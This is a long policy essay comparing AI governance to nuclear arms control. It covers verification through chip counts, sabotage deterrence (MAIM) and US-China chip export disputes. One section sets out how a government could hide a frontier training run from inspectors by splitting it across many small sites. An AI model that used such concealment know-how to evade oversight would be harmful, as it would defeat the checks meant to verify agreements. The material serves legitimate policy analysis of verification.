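Niall Ferguson, a historian and then a Bloomberg columnist, was gloomier in April 2023. In *The aliens have landed and we created them*, a column that Financial Advisor reprinted in full, he discussed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for a complete halt. Ferguson recalled the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put nuclear research under international control and the Soviet Union refused. He thought a freeze on AI had about the same chance of success. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975, was no more encouraging, because the Soviets kept making biological weapons.

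Halfway through his column, Ferguson dropped the nuclear comparison and instead compared AI to an invasion by aliens that humans had built. BusinessWorld, a Philippine newspaper, printed only the first half on 9 April, so its readers that day did not see the alien comparison.

The fullest version of this comparison is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), a guest essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, a month before Kissinger died. His coauthor, Graham Allison, is a Harvard political scientist known for his study of the Cuban missile crisis. They wrote that AI differs from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembles them. Private companies lead its development, its products are digital and so hard to count, and it is spreading too fast for long negotiations. They still considered the nuclear record the best guidance available, because it showed that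 enemies can find "islands of shared interests". They asked Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately at their next meeting and to appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists to advise them.

Kissinger and Allison dismissed a pause, a ban and a world regulator because each would require leading states to give up sovereignty. Yet they ended by recommending an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such an agency would require states to give up less sovereignty than Baruch's plan, under which an international body would have owned the weapons. But Kissinger and Allison had just described AI use as difficult to observe, and they did not explain what the agency's inspectors would examine.

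Friedman makes the comparison most vividly in his September 2025 column, where he asks readers to imagine that everyone owns a "nuclear bazooka" that becomes more accurate and better able to fire itself with every update. Mundie uses a similar image, of handing out nuclear weapons on street corners.

The comparison's popularity is weak evidence that it is right, because most of these people knew Kissinger or worked with him. Ferguson is his biographer. Eric Schmidt guided Kissinger's thinking on AI, spoke at the same cathedral forum, and wrote *Genesis* with Kissinger and Mundie, Friedman's adviser.

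### How Washington and Moscow limited their weapons

The simplest arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken about 12 hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in readable form. The two governments agreed to the hotline the following June. Neither had to limit its weapons or admit inspectors, so neither needed to check on the other. The hotline is the model for the incident channels that people now propose for AI.

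To limit nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union needed something they could count. In 1972 they froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles at 1,054 and 1,618 respectively. A launcher was usually a concrete silo that took months to build and could not move, so each side could photograph the other's from space. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them, so neither had to accept the other's word or let foreign officers onto its bases.

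When satellites alone could not verify compliance, negotiators often left the weapon out of the treaty. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 test-ban treaty excluded underground nuclear tests, which required intrusive checks. Moscow had offered to allow two or three inspections a year on its soil, but Washington wanted seven. On-site inspections became a normal part of Soviet-American treaties only in 1987, 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis.

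Countries without nuclear weapons accepted closer checks much earlier, under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the procedure. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit those places regularly to measure the material and check the layout of the buildings, and they look for signs of undeclared sites.

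Nuclear limits between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted as long as they suited both governments. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each agreed to restrict its missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack first. The nonproliferation treaty suited them because neither wanted more nuclear rivals. Once the shared interest weakened, so did the agreements. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, notes that the United States left one major missile treaty in 2019 and that Russia suspended its part in another in 2023.

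The 1972 freeze also had a loophole. Negotiators counted silos because they could see them, so the freeze limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then fitted more warheads, and their arsenals kept growing.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

Friedman concedes that governments owned the bomb, while private companies own AI. In 2022, according to figures Ferguson cites, companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models and academic institutions produced three. Private ownership makes arms control harder, but governments can still give companies orders, as the White House did when it restricted Mythos. AI's usefulness to civilians is a bigger obstacle. Civilians have no use for intercontinental missiles, so they lose nothing when governments limit them. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the American defence think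 tank CNAS, judged even a complete ban on military AI probably infeasible because the technology has so many civilian uses.

A more serious difference is that people can easily copy AI. Friedman also concedes this when he says that anyone can get AI through the companies that make it, especially in open-source form. Schmidt (2022), in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, pointed out that inspectors can count warheads, but that people can easily copy a trained AI system and run it on fairly small machines. The owner of a copied model may never know, because the original stays in place, whereas a stolen warhead would be missing from the stockpile.

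The NPT also had time to work, because a country that wanted a bomb had to spend years enriching uranium or making plutonium. Ferguson (2026) returns to the nuclear comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a research paper rather than a column, and asks Washington and Beijing for a similar regime covering models as capable as Mythos. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that other developers would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Governments took 23 years after Hiroshima to agree on the NPT, but a regime for Mythos would have had to be ready before rival models were. Kimi K3, which has some of the same abilities, appeared about three months after Mythos.

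Leads in AI are also shorter. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, while Chinese companies trail American ones by months. Kissinger and Allison accept that AI moves too fast for the old style of negotiation. The talks behind the 1972 agreements took two and a half years, long enough for an AI agreement to be several generations of models out of date. Friedman shares their urgency but proposes a task at least as large as those talks and does not say how long it would take.

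A short lead could also help because equal rivals find it easier to agree on equal limits. Ferguson notes that the Soviets refused to discuss limits until they had caught up, but he thinks China should want talks now because it is behind and vulnerable to an American attack. The officials in Ignatius's column describe China behaving as the Soviets did, and history better supports their view. A cap on computing power could keep China in second place, which gives Beijing a reason to wait until it catches up. It has less reason to delay an agreement to withhold hacking tools from the public, since that would not affect the ranking.

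Friedman also concedes that mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other in retaliation, does not apply when everybody has the weapon. By May 2026 Mundie was arguing that the two governments still deter each other in cyberspace. Neither man considers whether one government might gain by attacking the other's AI industry early.

A nuclear first strike stopped making sense once enough of the victim's missiles would survive to retaliate. Kissinger and Allison cite an American estimate from 1962 that even after a successful first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. If AI leaves nuclear forces intact, the country that leads in AI still has to fear such retaliation. LawAI therefore argues that the winner of an AGI race would not rule the world unless AGI undermined nuclear deterrence, and that if AGI did undermine it, everyone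 would be in danger no matter who won.

Ferguson fears that China might act before the question is settled. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and China might take control of the Taiwan Strait, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties there, to obtain the chips and deny them to America. This would be a first strike on the supply of AI, carried out without attacking a data centre. Ferguson thinks such a crisis is closer than most experts assume, but he infers this from what Xi might reasonably fear and offers no evidence that Beijing has such a plan. He does identify a risk in the case for racing to win, since a larger American lead would give a frightened China more reason to move early.

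### What inspectors could count

Although inspectors cannot count AI models, they can count the chips used to train them. Companies train frontier models in large data centres that hold tens of thousands of advanced chips, use as much electricity as a town and give off a great deal of heat. These data centres are therefore the closest AI equivalent to missile silos. *The Path to AI Arms Control* says little about this, but it proposes that the United States assess the computing capacity needed to train models.

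*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates the size of a hidden project. It considers a training run that takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly 50 times what outside researchers estimate for GPT-4. It assumes that the cheater has 740 days and that each chip can do 1,979 trillion operations a second, the top speed of Nvidia's H100, but manages 40 percent of that in practice.

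10²⁷ ÷ (1,979 trillion × 0.4 × 740 days in seconds) ≈ 19,800 chips

The paper puts the power use of 2,000 chips at 3.3 megawatts, so 19,800 chips would need about 33 megawatts, as much as roughly 27,000 American homes. Spreading the chips over more sites makes each site harder to find, because each site then draws less power.

| How the cheater arranges the chips | Time for the run | Power at each site | What inspectors could notice |
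|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 in one place | About 5 months | 165 megawatts | The building, its cooling and its power lines |
| 19,800 in one place | 2 years | 33 megawatts | An unusually large power supply, if they look for it |
| 2,000 at each of 10 sites | 2 years | 3.3 megawatts | A rise in the electricity use of a factory or similar host |
| 16 at each of about 1,300 sites | 2 years | 26 kilowatts | Very little from outside, but some of the many people involved might talk |

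A cheater would need longer than these times, because chips far apart lose time exchanging data. The paper also finds fewer than a thousand possible hosts in the United States, meaning sites where 3.3 megawatts would be less than a fifth of the electricity used. That count leaves out data centres and cryptocurrency mines, which a treaty would require owners to declare. A Chinese project would hide on China's grid, where possible hosts would need a separate count.

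*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways inspectors could find and monitor AI data centers, including satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, visits to check for hidden rooms, and security cameras. A building's power use over time may show whether its chips are training a model or answering users' questions. The paper warns that well-hidden sites and training spread over many small clusters would be hard to detect with these methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise treats satellite images as one tool among several.

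Inspectors could also trace the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which would leave about a million, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. That is a good result for a first count, but a million H100s could carry out about 50 of the two-year runs at the same time. A single cheater is very unlikely to hold all of them. The paper judges that a site with the power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, though it does not rule one out.

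The more a government stands to gain from cheating, the more reliable inspections must be. In the dark-compute paper's formula, a rational government cheats only if the gain times the chance of escaping detection exceeds the penalty times the chance of being caught. If the penalty equals the gain, a detection rate just above 50 percent is enough to deter cheating. If the government expects the gain to be ten times the penalty, inspectors must catch it more than 91 percent of the time. Cold War negotiators could tolerate some error because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the outcome of a war. Anyone who believes superintelligence brings world domination has to demand far more reliable inspections, and the same belief makes cheating more tempting.

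*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would make compliance easier to verify by moving nearly all AI chips into declared, monitored buildings. According to the paper, this should be straightforward for large data centres, which intelligence agencies probably know about already. The US and Chinese governments would worry that inspectors might steal their companies' secrets. Lawfare describes a partial cryptographic solution, in which a company runs an agreed test on its private data and proves to the other side that it ran that test and got the stated result, without handing over the data.

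Chips are also easier to count because few companies make advanced ones. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Chinese firm Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council regarded the export controls of October 2022 partly as arms control, because a Chinese military without the chips might be slower to build AI weapons, leaving time to agree on rules. But Washington imposed these controls on China alone, whereas both superpowers had accepted the 1972 freeze on launchers. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply to Kissinger and Allison, expresses doubt that Washington can recruit Beijing to stop the spread of dangerous AI while running controls aimed at China. A joint chip count would face the same difficulty, since Beijing might suspect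 that the count was really meant to enforce the controls.

Even an accurate chip count would become less useful as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, which is slower than most estimates of recent progress, a model that needs 19,800 chips today would need about 2,500 in three years. Those chips would draw about 4 megawatts, so a cheater could hide the project at one very large industrial site. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 Nvidia chips. Inspectors who kept the original threshold would repeat the mistake of 1972, when negotiators fixed the number of launchers but let each one carry more warheads. A workable treaty would have to lower its threshold regularly, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses and universities under inspection.

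Open weights pose a different problem, because counting chips helps monitor how a model is trained but not who has it afterwards. A Chinese company could train a model in a declared, inspected data centre and publish the weights the next day. Anyone could then run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Counting chips could therefore support a limit on training new frontier models, which is what people who fear loss of control or a rival's dominance usually want. It would do little about the small attackers Friedman described with his bazooka image, unless the agreement also restricted publication.

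### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Schmidt joined Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, in proposing a strategy similar to nuclear deterrence that could begin without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They expect a government to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner control over everyone else. Knowing this, each country would hold back. A worried government would start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if everything else failed.

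Schmidt had written three years earlier that detecting AI systems was difficult or impossible with existing technology. That view is compatible with MAIM, which targets the building where a company trains a model rather than copies of the trained model. Like the chip count, MAIM therefore depends on frontier training still needing large, visible sites.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM would be riskier between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack and Iran had none.

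In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable and found that AI clearly lacks four. A nuclear launch is unmistakable to radar and satellites, and the victim knows who did it. AI improves gradually, perhaps out of sight, and a cyberattack can be hard to trace. The two sides also do not yet share an understanding of the rules. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible, either. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation.

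Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a saboteur does not need to know who launched an attack, because nobody has attacked yet. They also propose a clear line that a rival must not cross, a "recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design their own successors without human help. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interfere. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, thinks it could take days or weeks. No one has observed a recursion, so no one can tell from the evidence which estimate is right, but MAIM fails if the shorter one is.

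Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), analysts at the American research organization RAND, raise a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Deterrence normally works because a country loses more by defying a threat than by giving in. But the three argue, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a country loses about as much by halting its own AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well press on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the project, make its owner spend money on defence and expose its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to delay a rival, though it does less to show that the threat would stop the rival from trying.

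MIRI's *Refining MAIM* connects the idea with Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which prompted Ferguson's column. Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on frontier development, with signatories willing to bomb data centres that broke it. Such a strike would enforce a rule that governments had already announced. Under the simplest form of MAIM, each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, which leaves much more room for mistakes.

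In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later quantified the dispute. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen, which is too low for Washington to count on MAIM to keep the peace. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and they are not fully independent, because China is more likely to attack if it expects America to back down.

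Some of the RAND analysts prefer to make the race less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose protecting the American AI industry against attack and preparing defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce, so that coming second would no longer look fatal. They too draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers became less nervous once they knew they could survive a first strike and retaliate.

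These plans conflict over whether to harden data centres against attack. MAIM works only while each country can see and damage the other's data centres, so Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways that a rival could interpret as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller want an AI industry that can withstand an attack. In 1972 Washington and Moscow faced a similar choice over missile defences and agreed to stay vulnerable, but by then each was sure that the other could destroy it, and neither Washington nor Beijing can yet be that sure about AI.

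## The argument that democracies must win the AI race

Frelinger and Mueller hoped to make second place in the AI race survivable. Writers who argue that democracies must win the race doubt that this would be possible if China came first, so they distrust any agreement that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

### Why they fear second place

The argument has three steps: AI will decide which countries have the strongest armies and economies, a country that falls behind may never catch up, and a country that holds back alone gives its lead to the others.

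The most concrete picture of a Chinese lead comes from a July 2026 editorial in The New York Times. The editorial board asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had obtained Anthropic's Mythos, or a model like it, before any American company did. Hackers linked to China had already broken into the systems of the American government, Microsoft and a large health insurer, and a group known as Volt Typhoon had tried to plant malicious software in American water and electricity systems. The scenario doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence, because a lead of a few months would be enough to do harm.

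The fear that a lost lead could never be regained depends on a forecast. Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) argues in *The AI danger that matters most?* that the real threat to humanity is Americans panicking, slowing AI down and losing to Communist China. He says that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles, America could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps build the next AI, so the leader's models would keep improving faster than anyone else's. Thiessen takes this point from Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, who says that a country could lose a lead it can never recover.

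Self-improving AI can make a lead more valuable without making it longer. If two countries follow the same path and the second starts six months later, the second stays six months behind however fast they both go. Being six months behind might mean having a slightly weaker chatbot if progress is slow, or facing weapons that nobody can yet counter if it is very fast. To make its lead permanent, the leading country would have to pull away by some other means, such as a bigger supply of chips, or use its head start to stop its rival from following.

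So far, countries have been able to catch up, as China largely did with far fewer chips. But people did most of the research in that period, and Thiessen is writing about a time when AI does it.

The claim about holding back alone is the simplest of the three, and writers stretch it furthest. It is an argument against an American pause that China ignores, yet the line under Thiessen's headline rejects a "nuclear-style freeze", and a nuclear freeze bound both superpowers. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, likewise complained that pacing AI together with China would mean "ceding the American edge". That would be true of a shared cap on AI capability, because China could catch up while America waited at the cap, but a shared limit on the pace of development would preserve the gap unless China cheated. The objection to a joint slowdown is therefore about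 cheating, which inspectors might catch at a large data centre but would probably miss at many small ones.

Rick Fisher, an American specialist on China's armed forces, argued in a June 2026 column that dominance should come before cooperation. But if Thiessen is right, Beijing would then have to bargain from a position no country could recover from, so it would have strong reason to resist before that point.

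### Three guest essays

Three heads of American technology companies made the case in major newspapers between 2023 and 2025. Each proposed a different remedy.

Alexander Karp runs Palantir, whose software helps American and allied forces select targets and plan missions. Karp (2023) wrote *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a guest essay in The New York Times of 25 July, in reply to the open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development. He grants that concerns about AI are "not unjustified" but calls a halt misguided because America's adversaries would carry on. He argues that free societies need hard power to prevail, and that in this century they will build it on software. He borrows from Thomas Schelling, an American game theorist who wrote in the 1960s that the power to hurt is bargaining power. In Karp's view, a country that can credibly threaten force negotiates better and may not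 have to fight.

Karp directs most of his anger at American engineers. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a military contract after its employees protested, and in 2019 Microsoft staff objected to working for the army. Karp complains that many such engineers will write software to place advertisements but not to help the Marines. He proposes a much closer partnership between the state and the technology industry. He also accepts some regulation, since he wants barriers that limit how far AI programs can connect themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control.

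The essay never names China. It mentions Russia only to say that Palantir had no business there to give up when Russia invaded Ukraine. Karp says other countries are pressing ahead with military AI but gives no example of what any of them is building. His argument against an American pause relies on readers already believing that rival countries won't pause.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more specific about the rival a year later. Altman, in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a guest essay in The Washington Post of 25 July 2024, offers readers a choice between a democratic AI led by the United States and an authoritarian one. "There is no third option," he writes. If authoritarian governments took the lead, he expects them to make American companies hand over users' data, and to use AI to spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons. He proposes four remedies:

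- Companies and the government should protect data centres against hackers who might steal a model's weights or its training data.
- The country should build many more data centres and power plants, and train more people to work on AI.
- Washington should state clearly how it will apply export controls, and which chips, data and code companies may keep in data centres abroad.
- Governments should create new bodies to set norms for AI. One might resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, and another might resemble ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates internet addresses.

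Altman says the last of these will require America to engage with China and keep up a dialogue on safety. That comes close to the third option he has just ruled out, a democratic lead with rules that China helps to shape. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024), an article in Fortune, lists all four remedies and mentions ICANN but leaves out his concession about dialogue with China. The omission makes Altman seem more combative than he does in his essay.

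Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the third essay with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal on 6 January, predicts that by 2027 AI will probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Amodei and Pottinger ask readers to picture "a country of geniuses contained in a data center". They expect whoever gains most in the next four years to be much stronger for decades, because advances in AI build on one another.

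Given that deadline, export controls would only have to hold China back long enough to get America through the critical years. Amodei and Pottinger want the government to track exported AI hardware and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners. Chinese firms had been using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still buy American chips. Amodei and Pottinger would let such countries have the chips only if their data centres met security standards that America could check and promised not to help China's AI efforts. At home, they want the government to assess how AI systems might threaten national security, and they welcome Trump's promise to cut regulations that delay data-centre construction.

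Two weeks after the essay appeared, DeepSeek released R1. Amodei and Pottinger's forecast about chips has been fairly accurate, since China's best chips are still behind Nvidia's. But the lead in chips did not produce a comparably large lead in models, and by mid-2026 the best Chinese models were months behind.

### Columnists and editorial boards

Regular columnists took up the argument as Trump's second administration began to relax the chip controls. Hal Brands, a professor of international relations and Bloomberg columnist, wrote in August 2025 that the country that leads in an era's main technologies usually sets that era's rules. In *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, Brands (2025) wrote that America was ahead but in a perilous position, partly because Trump was "gutting policies that might hold Beijing back".

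Brands doubts that the race has a single finishing line. In *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, a Bloomberg column that a Korean newspaper published in full, he says America leads in the most advanced models but thinks China is better at using AI in factories and government. Chinese companies also attract users abroad with open-weight models. He worries about Trump's plan to build huge data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because China might get access to the chips there and Iran might attack the centres. A country could therefore have the best model and still lose ground, which is hard to reconcile with Thiessen's view that one lead would be decisive.

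The New York Times editorial went into the most detail about policy. It asked the administration to refuse sales of Nvidia's second-best line of chips, the H200, unless officials became confident that the chips would not strengthen Chinese AI. It also wanted the ban on Nvidia's best chips, Blackwell, kept in place and extended to the next generation, Rubin. The editorial called for more staff at the agency that enforces the export controls, and for an end to Trump's quarrels with Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies America needs to make its chips. It also asked the administration to close loopholes that China had sometimes used, such as building data centres with advanced chips in Malaysia and Singapore.

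In May 2026 Friedman treated models like Mythos as a reason for Washington and Beijing to work together, while in July the editorial board treated Mythos as a reason to stay ahead of Beijing. Washington could try to do both, by warning China about software flaws while refusing to sell it chips, but neither Friedman nor the board explained how to keep one policy from undermining the other. The San Juan Daily Star ran a shortened version of the board's editorial, *The US is still winning the AI race. Trump could blow it*, that left out the comparisons with Soviet nuclear technology and Sputnik.

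Writers in the conservative press tend to describe higher stakes. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost* (2026) describes what is at risk as "Nothing less than freedom itself". When Amodei called in September 2026 for the AI industry to slow down, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published by the British site UnHerd, praised Trump's instincts on the race instead. The Free Beacon's editors told AI executives to "shut up and code" and endorsed a comparison between Amodei and J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom President Harry Truman called a "crybaby scientist" for regretting the atomic bomb. Karp had also cited Oppenheimer, but he admired the physicist's readiness to build the weapon first.

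### Removing rules or denying chips

People who agree that America must win the AI race can want opposite policies. Some want to free American companies from rules and sell their products everywhere. Others want to keep advanced chips from China and regulate the most powerful models at home.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, is the best-known advocate of deregulation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and by the next day he was citing it as a warning against regulation. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks objected to bans on new data centres and to proposals to require federal approval of models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. He prefers what he calls a targeted approach to particular risks.

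The approval process was still a proposal when Kimi K3 came out, so it cannot have let China catch up. Sacks's argument about the future is better. If an American agency blocks a dangerous model, a Chinese company may publish a similar one a few months later, and no American regulator can stop it. The delay might still give hospitals and banks time to repair their software, and Anthropic used its restricted release of Mythos for this purpose.

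Anthropic is the leading company on the other side. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, a response to the White House strategy of July 2025, called for strict export controls and for standards on how openly companies must describe their AI development. In June 2026 the company went further and proposed giving the government standing power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with fines linked to a company's worldwide revenue. Amodei's call for a slowdown that September again included export controls. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

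This position has some support in both parties. Dean Ball guided AI policy under Trump, and Ben Buchanan did so under Joe Biden. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026), a guest essay for The New York Times, they accept that America is competing with authoritarian powers but say it lacks a strong plan to protect itself from AI's dangers. The usual reply is that protective measures would slow America down. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the popular American blog Astral Codex Ten, answers that the United States has ten times China's computing power and can adopt some safety rules without losing the race. That is persuasive for rules that cause little delay, such as publishing test results. It is less persuasive for a delay of several months before each release, which could erase America's lead of only a few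 months.

The two groups also measure victory differently. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Sacks said he would define winning as the whole world consolidating around American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that "the metric is market share." Amodei and Pottinger want America to build very powerful AI first. Selling to China can increase a company's market share, but it may also help China build powerful AI sooner.

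### Whether to sell chips to China

The disagreement became a public fight in the second half of 2025. In August, Trump let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in exchange for giving the government 15 percent of the revenue. Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, described the deal on a podcast as "fifteen percent of the rope we're selling to hang ourselves", and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, repeated the remark in an article. In December, Trump approved sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, for a 25 percent share.

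Supporters of chip sales to China think Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips if they can buy them. Krishnan adds that each Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei and so slows its progress. Ron Wright, co-founder of a coalition of AI businesses, made the fullest case in a Washington Examiner guest essay, *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026). He would hold back the newest chips and sell those a generation or two older. He argues that after America tightened its controls in 2022, China put more effort into its own chips, and its AI companies learned to build good models with less computing power. Chinese firms now sell chips, cloud services and software together abroad, often at lower prices than American firms. Wright argues that developers and governments that build their systems on Chinese technology will find it hard to switch. He also points out that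 foreign sales pay for American research.

Other writers on the right agree with him. Phil Kerpen (2026), in The Washington Times, wants America to compete in the market rather than restrict its own trade. *Winning the AI Race Requires Actually Competing* (2026) similarly argues that the countries that build the most will win.

The editorial boards of three leading newspapers opposed selling American chips to China. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Says Chips Ahoy to Xi Jinping* (2025) rejects what it calls the best argument for sales, that they would keep China dependent on American chips. It argues that Beijing is subsidizing Chinese chip makers to end that dependence, and can order Chinese companies to use domestic chips if they improve. The editorial adds that American AI developers were short of computing power, so every chip sold to China left one fewer for them.

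The Washington Post (2025) opposed selling H200 chips to China in an editorial that otherwise defended free trade. It cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the sales would shrink America's lead over China in AI computing power in 2026 from about tenfold to fivefold.

Pottinger returned to the subject that month with Buchanan in a New York Times guest essay, *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy* (Buchanan and Pottinger, 2025). They cite testimony by Trump's own officials that China would make just 200,000 AI chips a year, and they say the democratic world would make more than ten million better ones. They put the computing power that China produces at 1 to 3 percent of what American companies produce. This gap is far wider than the Post's ten to one, but the Post's figure is for the computing power each country has, wherever the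 chips were made. If both figures are roughly right, China depends heavily on chips it buys, smuggles or rents from abroad, and controls on those chips could make a large difference.

China clearly wanted an independent chip industry long before the main controls of 2022. Buchanan and Pottinger describe a Chinese push of around $200 billion that began in 2014, and The Free Press (2025), an American opinion site, goes back further, to China's first transistor in 1956. This history weakens Wright's argument that the controls encouraged China to make its own chips, but it doesn't refute it, because China could have worked harder at a goal it already had once the controls cut off supplies.

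In September 2025 Beijing told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which suggests that China was not dependent on them. Buchanan and Pottinger wrote in December that Chinese companies had "jumped at the chance" to buy the H200, but no sale had gone through by the time of the New York Times editorial in July. The editorial board thought China was holding out for better chips. Trump's decision had therefore neither made China dependent nor given it the computing power that critics feared.

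Congress has mostly sided with the critics. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to adversaries, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Lawfare. *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?* (2026), in the conservative Daily Signal, supports a second bill that would require exporters to fit chips with location tracking. When Neil Chilson argued in The Wall Street Journal that the OVERWATCH Act would help China by making American firms less competitive, Sobolik replied that the controls did not seem to be hurting Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just boasted that demand for computing was growing exponentially.

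| Writer | Sell advanced chips to China? | New rules for AI at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, in Axios | Yes, with the best held back | Targeted measures only, and no approval before release |
| Wright, in the Washington Examiner | Yes, those a generation or two old | "Thoughtful guardrails", without details |
| The Wall Street Journal, editorial | No | Not discussed |
| The New York Times, editorial | No, and tighten the controls | Not discussed |
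| Amodei and Pottinger | No, and close the loopholes | Assess security threats, and cut rules that delay data centres |
| Anthropic | No | Transparency standards, and later a government power to block releases |

Many opponents of chip sales have made their case without discussing how to make American AI safer. The two editorials explained how to keep China from getting a dangerous model, but not what to do if an American company carelessly built one.

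Much of the chip dispute depends on how soon each side expects superintelligence. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, from the American think tank Brookings, argues that if superintelligence is a few years away, extra computing power for China now could be decisive, and no amount of revenue would make up for it. If it is far off or never comes, America may gain more from decades of customers. Krishnan has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction, while Amodei expected something close to it by 2027, which helps explain why they disagree about chips. Buchanan and Pottinger also make an argument that applies on either timeline, which is that China's armed forces could use the chips for hacking, intelligence analysis and existing weapons.

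### Authors with something to sell

Karp sells military software, Altman and Amodei sell AI models, and Brose sells weapons, so all of them would probably earn more if Washington believed it was in a race. In *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, David Meyer (2023) made this complaint in Fortune the day after Karp's essay appeared.

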